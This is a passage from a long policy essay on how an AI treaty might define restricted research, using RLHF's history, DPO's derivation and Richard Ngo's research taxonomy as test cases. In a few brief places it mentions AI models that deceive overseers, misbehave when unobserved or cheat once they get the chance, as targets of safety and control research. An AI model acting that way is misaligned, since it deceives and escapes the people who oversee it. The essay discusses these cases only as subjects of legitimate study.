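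The checklist for researchers that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in June 2022 counts "executing clear instructions, helpfulness" among general capabilities. InstructGPT, which had come out three months earlier, was better than GPT-3 at both, so its main result was a capabilities gain by this definition too, regardless of how it scored on the reading tests.

This is the clearest case of an effect-based standard covering RLHF before ChatGPT. If people choose between outputs of varying competence and usually choose the more competent one, training on their choices rewards competence. Someone could have made this argument in 2017 without running any experiments. But it doesn't establish how large the effect will be, and the copied summaries of 2019 show that raters sometimes reward something else. The argument would also have applied to film recommendations, which the post mentions alongside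 summaries and which nobody regards as a step towards superintelligence.

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger group tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are just the more capable ones. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's score on this combination was its capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

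The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI judge scores as a stand-in for human preference, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two measures of "alignment" tracked general capability about as closely as a typical capabilities test did. Both also correlated strongly with the computation used in training. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could advertise a bigger model as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

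These figures can't show that RLHF raises capabilities, because the correlation compares rankings. If RLHF raised every chat model's rating by the same amount and did nothing for its capabilities, the rankings and the correlation would stay the same. A high correlation shows that people prefer the more capable models among those with similar tuning. When only one of two models has had the tuning, as in OpenAI's comparison of the smallest InstructGPT with the largest GPT-3, people may well prefer the much less capable one. To classify a technique, as a treaty must, an assessor needs to test the same base model with and without it on a wide range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to this in 2022 than Ren and colleagues, whose method classifies benchmarks.

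Later work by some of the same researchers shows that the separation can succeed. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, separately from whether those beliefs are true. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This fits the prediction in the earlier forum post that a narrow definition of honesty would separate it from capabilities.

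The forum post therefore did well on both honesty and preferences. Even so, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, warn against relying on such reasoning. They set out plausible arguments for and against several areas of safety research and found it difficult to predict from them which benchmarks would be independent of capabilities. This is a problem for any rule based on expected effects. In 2017, when restricting RLHF would have made the most difference, an assessor would have had little except such arguments to go on.

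## Definitions by a list of methods

Under a list-based rule, drafters write down the methods or fields they want to restrict, and officials compare each project with the list. They only have to recognise what the research is, whereas an effect-based rule requires them to forecast what it will do.

Drafters can ban particular methods, such as training a language model with reinforcement learning, or whole fields, such as natural language processing. They can also list the permitted methods and ban everything else. The choice matters most for methods that nobody has thought of yet. Until somebody adds it to the list, a new method is legal under a list of banned methods and illegal under a list of permitted ones. Under a list of banned fields, a new method is legal unless it belongs to one of them.

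A list's main advantage is that researchers can read it before they start work. Scher thinks that penalties under a treaty could plausibly include prison, and it seems unfair to jail people for misjudging whether an improvement would be "significant". A list also makes compliance easier to check. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only what matters for compliance, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, without showing inspectors the company's secrets. RLHF code trains one model on pairs of answers and then uses its scores to update another, so it would be fairly easy to spot this way, but nobody could tell from the code how much better the updated model would be.

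How easily compliance can be checked depends on the definition's wording. Inspectors might enforce a treaty banning all new training by monitoring how much power and memory bandwidth the chips use, but Scher expects most realistic definitions to be harder to enforce. Someone would probably have to look at the code to enforce a ban on RLHF that left other fine-tuning legal.

### A reconstruction of a 2017 list

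No government drew up a list of AI research to halt in 2017, so any such list has to be reconstructed. The best guide to what safety researchers would have advised is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose authors included Christiano, Amodei and Schulman. It discusses an office-cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work properly by inspecting the office for hours, but can't do this for every training example. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight and treats it as a safety issue because a robot that learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, might hide the mess under a rug.

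One of the paper's proposed solutions is to train a model to predict the reward from a small number of evaluations and use its predictions elsewhere. The paper suggests trying this on simple control tasks, then Atari games, then tasks such as robot locomotion where a person gives the rewards directly. A year later, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari systems on human comparisons. Drafters who consulted the leading safety paper of the time would therefore have found something very close to RLHF on the list of research to encourage, along with a remark that the approach would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general, whatever its relevance to safety.

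The drafters would probably have worried mostly about game-playing systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, partly through deep reinforcement learning, and similar methods had been used to train systems to play Atari games. The table lists some entries the drafters might have chosen.

| Possible entry in 2017 | Christiano and colleagues' experiments (2017) | InstructGPT (2022) |
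|---|---|---|
| Ban on deep reinforcement learning | Covered | Covered, because OpenAI used PPO |
| Ban on systems that play games or make plans | Atari experiments covered | Not covered |
| Ban on language processing | Not covered | Covered |
| Exemption for safety research, including learning from limited human oversight | Exempt | Probably exempt |

A ban on deep reinforcement learning would have covered the 2017 paper, which has the phrase in its title. The reason would have been the algorithms that played the games, so the ban would also have covered a paper that trained the same systems on the ordinary Atari score, with no human feedback. If the ban had lasted another five years, it would have covered InstructGPT too. But by the end of 2020 the most impressive new AI system was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text without reinforcement learning. Drafters who revisited the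 list then might reasonably have dropped reinforcement learning and added large language models.

The 2017 paper belonged to both a banned field and an exempt one, so drafters would have had to decide in advance which entry took priority. The right label is still disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts RLHF as research on preventing harm from current AI systems. Ren and colleagues set out a case against treating scalable oversight as safety work. On that argument, developers of very advanced systems will need better-than-human feedback anyway, so scalable oversight is a late stage of ordinary capabilities research.

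A real list from the period can help check the reconstruction. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked the public which emerging technologies it should consider for new export controls. Its request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The 11 entries for AI included neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, planning (with game playing as an example), natural language processing (with machine translation as the only example) and expert systems, which were most popular in the 1980s. The list did not mention chatbots or learning from human preferences.

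RLHF fell under at least two of these entries, but so did nearly everything else in AI. A list that covers the whole field will include whatever turns out to matter, but it doesn't help anyone find it. The officials, however, offered the categories only as places to look for specific technologies, and they asked for advice on how to define those technologies.

The notice also left "fundamental research" uncontrolled, which in US export rules means, roughly, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Every main RLHF paper before ChatGPT would probably have qualified. The controls would have mattered only for details that OpenAI did not publish, such as how it trained its commercial models.

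### The MIRI list of 2025

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts four categories of research. Only the category on better methods for training general-purpose systems could cover RLHF, and that category includes the effect test. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues, whose examples include brain-inspired AI and older rule-based AI, would restrict those kinds only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

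The explanatory notes come closer to a plain list of methods. They mention the algorithms used in pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). A separate definition of "methods used to create frontier models" covers network designs, data selection and generation, and training algorithms such as reinforcement learning. It includes RLHF and other post-training methods but leaves out prompting, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

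That entry would have been much harder to write in 2017. "Post-training" is now a standard stage in building a language model largely because of InstructGPT and its successors. According to a footnote on the book's website, AlphaGo doesn't fit cleanly into the modern scheme of pre-training, post-training and inference. Drafters in 2017 would have taken AlphaGo as the leading example of advanced AI and divided up the subject to suit it.

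So the 2025 list's coverage of RLHF is hardly evidence that such lists work. A fairer test would be whether the list covers the next method of similar importance, and nobody can run that test yet. The notes have one advantage over the reconstructed list, since "post-training" is broad enough to include many methods that don't exist yet, but it is that broad because it covers almost everything anyone does to a model after its initial training.

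### Substitutes for a named method

Narrower entries are easier to avoid. If a treaty had banned reinforcement learning against a learned reward (RLHF in the narrow sense), a developer could instead have trained the model to imitate highly rated answers, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002.

A developer could also keep the reward model and skip the training. The language model writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being excellent, the chance that at least one of 16 is excellent is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. But every reply takes about 16 times as much computation. The developer can avoid most of that extra computation by training the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers.

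The closest substitute is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train a model directly on people's choices and aim for the same result as RLHF. The argument is short. For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and the average is over the answers that the policy gives. This is the penalised reward from the standard method. Now define a new set of probabilities,

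π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

which starts from the original model and shifts probability towards answers with a high reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

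This formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by working backwards from the policy to the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the terms with Z cancel:

P(A beats B) = σ(β log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B) / π_ref(B))).

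The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the answers. A developer can replace π* with the model being trained and adjust that model until the formula fits the recorded choices, using the same kind of loss that would otherwise train a reward model.

For example, suppose the answers A and B, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. With β at 0.5, the best policy under RLHF gives A 88% of the time and B 12%. Putting those percentages into the last formula gives σ(1), or 73%, which is the reward model's original prediction. DPO trains the policy directly so that the formula gives 73%, and the policy that does this gives A 88% of the time.

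In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices and there is enough data. Their results can still differ, partly because DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons while RLHF generates new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. A ban that pushed developers from RLHF to DPO might therefore have helped them.

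DPO came out in May 2023, too late to replace RLHF in ChatGPT. It isn't clear whether a ban would have made someone find it sooner. The formula for π* was already known, and developers would have had a strong reason to look for a legal alternative. But Rafailov and colleagues were trying to simplify a widely used method, and a ban would have left much less to simplify.

Lawyers could also argue about whether a ban on reward models covers DPO. The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Rafailov and colleagues describe the trained network as representing both the language model and an implicit reward. Broader wording would avoid that argument but would also cover more ordinary work, as the table shows.

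| Wording of the ban | Full RLHF | Imitating highly rated answers | Showing the best of several answers | DPO | Other work covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against a learned reward | Yes | No | No | No | Some robotics |
| Reward models trained on human judgements | Yes | No | Yes | Arguable | Some search engines |
| Training any model on human judgements of outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the reward model | Yes | Film recommendations, spam filters |
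| Post-training algorithms | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Research on most kinds of fine-tuning |

Even a definition that refers to "human judgements" would miss methods in which a language model does the judging. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which people only write the criteria and a model produces the preference data. Broadening the wording to cover each omission makes it less like a description of a recognisable method and more like a description of a whole field, so the list gradually loses the clarity that made it attractive.

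### Adding methods as they appear

The MIRI draft tries to deal with this by letting officials change the list. A research division within the treaty's technical body could redefine the restricted categories as conditions change or when researchers ask it to. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries at once, for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

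Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The act restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it judged safe to publish. People call the act's restriction the "born secret" rule because information in these categories is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out on their own.

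The precedent supports having an agency make everyday decisions about a boundary. It is less helpful as a model for a list that grows, because the commission's main job was to remove things. Its subject was also much easier to describe, since physicists knew by 1946 what an atomic bomb was and which materials it needed, whereas AI researchers in 2017 didn't know which of their methods would matter most. Even so, Congress had to loosen the law in 1954 to make room for a civilian nuclear industry. It is still unresolved whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

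A similar rule for AI training methods would have restricted RLHF as soon as Christiano and colleagues had it working. They would then have applied for its release, and officials would very likely have approved it after seeing it used only to play Atari games and make a robot do backflips.

At the end of 2017, an agency would have had little reason to add RLHF to its list. At the end of 2020, after the results on Reddit summaries, a careful agency might have put the method under monitoring, but software that summarised posts would not have justified using the emergency power. The InstructGPT results gave a much stronger reason to act, so the most likely date for a ban is spring 2022. By then, two companies had built assistants with RLHF, and the method had been published. A ban could still have stopped law-abiding companies from using it, but couldn't have made it secret again. ChatGPT was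 finished by 29 November, so a new restriction on research at that point would have come too late to stop its training.

This timetable is optimistic because it assumes that both governments would have agreed. The United States had the two leading companies and might have been reluctant to ban their best new method. A list that can be revised also still depends on judgements about effects. Officials add a method when they think it will matter, so they face the same forecasting problem as an assessor under an effect-based rule. But between revisions, researchers at least know which methods are restricted.

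### Approved methods for larger training runs

The draft's other remedy is a list of approved techniques, kept by the technical body. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the list, so the rule wouldn't depend on officials noticing a new method in time. Developers would have to submit their code and data before a run, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would be exempt from this rule but not from the separate ban on restricted research.

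Scher considers such reviews especially valuable against secret projects. A group might discover a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. Large clusters are much harder to hide, and an inspector there only has to check whether the algorithms are already known or irrelevant to advanced AI.

This would have suited RLHF rather well, at least if inspectors counted the computation used to train the base model. The experiments of 2017 and the 1.3-billion-parameter summariser of 2020 were too small to need approval. The first model to need approval would probably have been the 6.7-billion-parameter version. If OpenAI trained its base model on as much text as GPT-3, that took about

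3.1 × 10^23 × 6.7 / 175 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

just over the limit. Safety researchers could therefore have developed RLHF freely on small models, and officials would have had to make a decision in 2020, when OpenAI wanted to scale it up. They would have had real evidence by then and would still have been two years ahead of ChatGPT.

The draft's definitions describe post-training as its own training run, which suggests that inspectors should count its computation separately. On that reading, none of OpenAI's published RLHF runs up to InstructGPT needed approval, and the list of approved methods would not have included RLHF at any classification date. Drafters could fix this by requiring developers to add up the computation from all of a model's training.

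Whoever writes the list would also have to define what counts as a technique. By the end of 2017, nearly every part of InstructGPT's training was public: supervised learning, the Bradley-Terry model, PPO and penalties for drifting from a reference model. An inspector who checked the parts one by one might have approved them all. But if every new combination needs approval, the technical body will spend much of its time reviewing routine engineering, since almost any training run combines known techniques in a slightly new way.

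### What remains unsettled

MIRI's researchers don't claim to have solved these problems. When a reader asked online for a category that would work in practice, one of the draft's authors replied that they had no good answers yet on what Article VIII should say in detail, and might spend a couple of months on it as a next big project.

The reader had offered some suggestions, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. One was to make researchers declare a specific task, which couldn't be as broad as predicting text. The Atari experiments and the Reddit summaries would have passed, while InstructGPT would have failed. Another was to ban any system that would work well if other researchers copied it into a different domain. That would have banned RLHF in June 2017, since the first paper used it on both robots and video games. It would also have banned most of the basic tools of machine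 learning, which are useful because they work in so many domains.

Scher's June 2026 paper gives an example of a more concrete rule. To keep AI systems from automating AI research, a treaty might require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. The data limit would avoid having to name any algorithm. Scher cautions that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do, so the test scores would be less reliable than the data limit. The data limit would not have stopped RLHF, which worked on models whose fine-tuning data contained very little code.

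## Definitions by the researcher's purpose

Under an intent-based rule, whether research is restricted depends on why it is being done, which an assessor doesn't need to know to forecast a method's effects or look it up on a list. For example, a treaty could restrict better training methods in general but exempt research meant to make AI safer. Such a rule is appealing in the case of RLHF because a safety team and a product team could run almost the same experiment, and many people would want to protect the safety team's work and stop the product team's.

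An assessor could look for the purpose in the motives that researchers usually state in their papers and interviews, or in plans, budgets and the use of the results. The second kind of evidence is harder to fake because a company would have to spend money to match its story. The assessor could also disregard the people and examine the type of research question, such as why a model misleads its judges or how to raise its average score. These sources may conflict. For example, someone who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may work for a year on raising average scores for a company that wants more customers.

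### What RLHF's developers said before ChatGPT

In 2017, the stated and documented purposes were both mostly about safety. Christiano and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement learning more widely useful, but they also hoped that powerful systems would one day serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, pledged it $30 million that year. In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Christiano treated inferring human preferences as a subgoal of alignment research.

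In a 2018 podcast interview, he said his work grew out of a wish to do the most good for the most people. He expected machines to make most of the world's decisions eventually, and feared that machines trained to earn profits or attract clicks would take the world in a bad direction. He also said safe AI had to be good at its job, because if companies had to choose between the most effective system and the one that most reliably did what people wanted, competition would push them towards the effective one. To prevent this, either everyone would have to agree to hold back, or researchers would have to remove the trade-off.

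On this view, an alignment method that made products much worse would be a failure. Commercial usefulness was therefore part of the safety plan in 2018, before OpenAI had an RLHF product to sell. An assessor who heard the interview would have found a sincere safety motive and been warned that success would look like a better product. A rule that exempted research done mainly for safety would very likely have exempted this work, but one that required safety to be the only purpose would not have, since the 2017 paper gave two purposes.

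The later papers mix the aims more closely. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues described learning rewards for language as a key to making reinforcement learning both "practical and safe". In the introduction to their 2020 paper on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that long-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part". Near the end, they wrote that their primary motive was the benefits of aligning algorithms with designers' preferences, and their near-term example was YouTube recommending click-bait. The two statements are compatible, but an assessor deciding whether the main purpose was to prevent a catastrophe could have quoted either one.

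A job advertisement from the same year is more revealing. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020), Christiano wrote that success would directly reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He also wrote that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to "OpenAI's bottom line", because OpenAI would have a much better product if the model tried to help users instead of predicting internet text. His team divided its work into three parts:

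- 20% was applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's commercial service.
- 60% was extending the methods to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, such as summarising more text than they had time to read.
- 20% was conceptual research and experiments with debates between people.

One reader replied that they could imagine paying for the best possible text predictor, but not for one made worse by somebody's idea of helpfulness. Another comment pointed out that predicting internet text was the goal of only a minority of customers' applications. An assessor could have learned from this page alone that there was commercial demand for the method.

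In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. He had catastrophe in mind, since he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. But his definition also describes what a paying customer wants. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues, writing for OpenAI's Alignment team, presented InstructGPT as progress in aligning models with their users' intentions. They added that they had aligned it to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. By then an assessor who was told that the work was "for alignment" couldn't tell whether it was for safety or for a product, because it was for both.

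### Whose purpose counts, and for how long

InstructGPT's 20 authors can't all have had the same purpose. Two of them, Christiano and Amanda Askell, had moved to other organisations by the time the paper came out. A third, Schulman, wanted to make useful things, in Christiano's view. In 2019 their employer, OpenAI, had set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft had put in $1 billion. A good part of the work might have been exempt if the individual researchers' purposes count, but if the employer's purpose counts, it is hard to see how research on its main product could have been.

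Knowing who paid for the research doesn't settle the matter either. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 forum post by an employee of Open Philanthropy, argued that aligning existing models was a promising kind of work on AI risk, at least for models that were or could become better than people at some task. The post stressed that the funder was very uncertain about making this a priority. Still, a charity worried about human extinction might have paid for much the same experiments as a company that wanted a better product.

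If officials had looked only at a team's main purpose, they would have exempted the part of Christiano's team's work that mattered most for ChatGPT. The team had seven people in late 2020, and its applied work, 20% of the total, was equivalent to about one and a half people. OpenAI could have said truthfully that the team worked mostly on long-term safety, but the applied work led to InstructGPT.

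An exemption could instead end when someone starts applying the method to a commercial service. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the exemption by late 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. The change would have been easy to notice, since OpenAI mentioned it in a public job advertisement.

Ending a team's exemption doesn't take back what it has already published. Stiennon and colleagues had released their human comparisons, and any company could read how they had trained their models. An agreement would also need to restrict the method's use in products, which would require describing the method and so raise all the same difficulties as a list. The agreement could require exempt researchers to keep their results confidential, but a safety method does little good if the developers who need it can't learn about it.

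In an online discussion in mid-2022, one safety researcher defended the field's earlier work on human feedback but advised other safety researchers not to spend much more time refining the method, for example by reducing the number of human judgements it needed. The researcher reported that most practitioners agreed. That would have been a good reason to end the exemption for such refinements, but the exemption would have ended only a few months before ChatGPT's release.

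### Ngo's classification by type of research

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo suggests judging the research itself. He argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful terms for describing AI systems, but that they cause problems when people use them to sort research by its effects.

He argues that important research tends to connect subjects in ways that become clear only as the work proceeds. Early physicists, for example, studied the motions of the stars and arrived at laws that also govern objects on earth. His first example from AI is RLHF, which made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Another is research on supervising AI systems, which also helps developers produce better training data. He cites a paper in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

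Safety researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research looks useless or harmful to them. For example, Christiano quoted Yudkowsky in an advertisement calling the 2020 summary results directly relevant to real alignment problems, but according to a comment below it, Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed".

Ngo's last reason is that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research, because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far.

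Ngo recommends looking for two properties instead of effects. The first is a focus on the worst case. Most research improves a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent rare and serious misbehavior, especially when a model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this with computer security, which companies tend to neglect unless it is some team's main job. The second property is an interest in understanding how models think. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviorists held that scientists could study only what people and animals did. Cognitivists studied the mental processes behind the behavior, and he wants researchers to do the same with neural networks.

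Combining the two properties gives this table, with Ngo's examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks) |
| Behaviorist science | Optimization science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight | AI control (keeping possibly misaligned models from doing harm) |
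| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo defines capabilities research as work close to the top-left corner of his table and alignment research as work close to the bottom-right corner, with a spectrum between them. The table puts RLHF nearer to capabilities, one square away from scaling and three from agent foundations, the mathematical study of how intelligent agents reason. Ngo doesn't count squares himself, and he calls the exact placement subjective.

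The individual papers could arguably go even further left, because their main results were average scores on games and average preferences between answers. The 2020 paper's test of training too hard against a reward model fits the pessimistic column better. Ngo doesn't explain why he put RLHF in that column, but presumably it is because developers use RLHF to suppress bad outputs as well as to improve ordinary ones.

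An assessor could therefore have refused RLHF an exemption in 2017 by reading one paper, without forecasting anything or questioning anyone's sincerity. No test based on the researchers' motives would have excluded it so early. But the test that excluded RLHF would also have excluded the basic engineering that Christiano thought safety researchers had to do before studying harder problems. Research in the alignment corner isn't harmless either. Ngo himself notes that MIRI kept its research on agent foundations secret because it might advance capabilities.

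A reviewer of Ngo's post suggested replacing "worst case" with a distinction between robust and fragile methods. A fragile method works only if its users can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one. RLHF fits this description well, since developers collect new comparisons and retrain the model when it goes wrong. The reviewer also wanted research that helps explain people as well as machines, because people are confused about their own preferences. RLHF does this only partly, since it uses people's choices but mostly treats their confusion as noise.

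### Whether motives are easier to judge

A commenter on Ngo's post preferred a simpler definition, in which research counts as alignment research if the researcher's main goal is to work out how to make AI aligned. The commenter argued that people usually just state their motives, and that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-run impact of their work or its place in Ngo's table. Christiano's experience supports this. He could explain clearly why he was developing RLHF, but he later called his estimate of how much it had sped up AI a wild guess.

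Ngo replied that the commenter's definition would count designing a training run for a frontier model as alignment research if the designer's purpose was to study alignment on it. His second example was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Under the definition, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. Ngo also worried that grants would go to people who said the right things, and that sorting researchers by motive would make the field factional.

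For a treaty, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even the main defender of considering motives in that discussion wasn't asking officials to rely on them. The commenter wanted to persuade people to change what they work on, and explicitly set aside the question of which research to publish or restrict. The commenter also thought funders should judge a proposal by its usefulness for alignment, not by the applicant's intentions.

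Motives can still help predict what a researcher will do next. Another participant would rather hire people who care about how AI turns out, believing that they choose more useful problems. Christiano's motives were a good guide to his own career. After the Reddit summaries, he turned to tasks that people can judge only with AI's help, and then left OpenAI to work on theory. But his motives were little help in predicting what other people would do with RLHF.

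### Requiring a plan or an argument

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* classifies research mainly by type of question and, to a lesser extent, by purpose. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its definition includes research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and on which work would reduce that risk. It also includes technical research that, if successful, could help make the risk extremely low, such as work on ensuring that AI systems' objectives don't encourage them to deceive their overseers or amass resources.

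The institute's examples of work that increases the general competence of AI systems are better generative modelling and agents that can pursue objectives when they see only part of their environment. Such work qualifies only as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying them to minimize existential risk".

The 2017 RLHF paper would have had a good case under this definition, which includes solving problems that earlier safety research identified as important. The leading safety paper of 2016 had listed learning from limited human oversight as one such problem. If an assessor had objected that the Atari-playing systems were just more competent agents, Christiano could have pointed to his plan to build amplification on top of RLHF. Such a plan would have mattered more for InstructGPT, because the assessor would have had to decide whether making a commercial model follow instructions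 was a step towards preventing a catastrophe or simply an improvement to the product.

A plan is more useful to an assessor than a motive because it has steps and dates. Christiano's plan for amplification, for example, fell well behind schedule. If a plan's safety steps are repeatedly delayed while the products are released, officials have a reason to reassess it, even if they don't doubt anyone's honesty.

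Christiano's own standard in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* requires an argument instead of a plan: each project has to show how it would help fix an important failure. Apart from helping people judge difficult answers, he was particularly interested in these kinds of work:

- preventing failures that are very rare or that developers can't train against directly
- fixing cases in which a model seems to know something but doesn't tell its users, or knows what they want and does something else
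- creating small, controlled examples of the failures that could eventually be catastrophic, such as a system that behaves well until it has a chance to cheat

A paper that only made RLHF cheaper would fail this test. InstructGPT is harder to classify. Christiano was willing to include everyday failures such as obvious untruths, provided that they were clearly alignment problems. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, but to count GPT-3's fabrications as alignment problems, an assessor would want evidence that it had the correct information and still gave false answers.

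He published this standard after ChatGPT came out, and he didn't mean it as a test of whether research would speed up AI. He still favoured collecting better feedback and training models on examples designed to make them fail, and he expected both to make AI systems more useful in practice. His standard works well for excluding product work labelled as alignment, but it would allow much real safety work with commercial side effects, such as RLHF in 2017.

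### False claims and sincere mistakes

An exemption for safety research would give every AI company a reason to describe its product research as safety research. OpenAI was already calling its models more or less "aligned" by 2021, and some safety researchers complained at the time that the usage was confusing. Under a treaty with such an exemption, the same choice of words could decide whether a project was legal.

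The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly a test of purpose can fail. It prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so countries can still make vaccines. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme.

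Its wording does have the advantage that quantities are physical evidence of purpose, since nobody needs tonnes of anthrax to develop a vaccine. An AI treaty could rely on similar evidence, such as the size of the model and the source of the data. Fine-tuning a company's largest model on its customers' requests looks more like product development than training a small model on a few thousand comparisons does. But this evidence is weaker than a stockpile of anthrax, because safety researchers often have good reasons to use the best models. Christiano's advertisement, for example, presented access to state-of-the-art systems as one of the team's main advantages.

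People who sincerely want to make AI safer can also speed up its development, and even a perfect test of sincerity would not detect this. Habryka complained that Christiano had underestimated the commercial effects of RLHF, and proof of good intentions would not have answered that complaint. A safety motive may even increase such side effects, because safety researchers want other developers to adopt their methods and so have a reason to publish them along with data and code. A product team that had discovered RLHF might have kept it secret for a while.

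### Using purpose to decide how closely to look

The best reply to these objections is to use purpose only to decide how closely officials review a project, while applying the same rules on what is allowed to everyone. A safety team might register its plans once a year, for example, while a product team would need a review before each large experiment. A company that lied about its purpose would get lighter reviews but no permission to do anything forbidden. Inspectors could also compare its conduct with the plans it had registered.

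Under such a system, OpenAI would have registered its RLHF project in 2017 and continued it. In late 2020 it would have had to report that the team was applying the method to a commercial service, which would have triggered the closer reviews. Officials would probably have seen the InstructGPT results before the public did, but they would still have needed another rule to decide whether to stop the work.

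The system has an obvious weakness in this case because RLHF came from a safety team, where officials would have been looking least. Every project would therefore need a minimum level of review, and developers would have to report any change in a project's purpose. Such changes are much easier to check than motives. At OpenAI, researchers moved to production work, part of a safety team became a separate team, and customers' requests became training data. Inspectors could have confirmed all three changes from the company's records.

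## Classifying preference-learning research now

Since 2022, research on training models from judgements of their outputs has split into several lines, only some of which use human judges. A treaty drafted today would have to classify each one. The five lines below cover much of the current work, and all of them draw on RLHF.

### Five lines of work

Researchers who work on reward models want scores that match human judgement more closely and are harder to exploit. In June 2025, a team led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick out the best of several answers. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the team's earlier test. The models that did well on it also chose better answers when used to select one of many written by a language model.

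AI judges do the work that OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. One language model grades another's answers according to written instructions, which is much cheaper than paying people. In July 2025, researchers at Scale AI gave the judge a checklist for each question, with items like whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect, and used the result as the reward. At best, models trained this way scored over a quarter higher on a set of medical questions than models trained on a single overall grade from the judge.

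Some tasks don't need a judge because a computer can check the answer. Training a model on them is similar to RLHF but is barely preference learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that such training had raised its experimental model R1-Zero's accuracy from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. DeepSeek later reported that turning its base model into the finished R1 had cost about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for training the base model.

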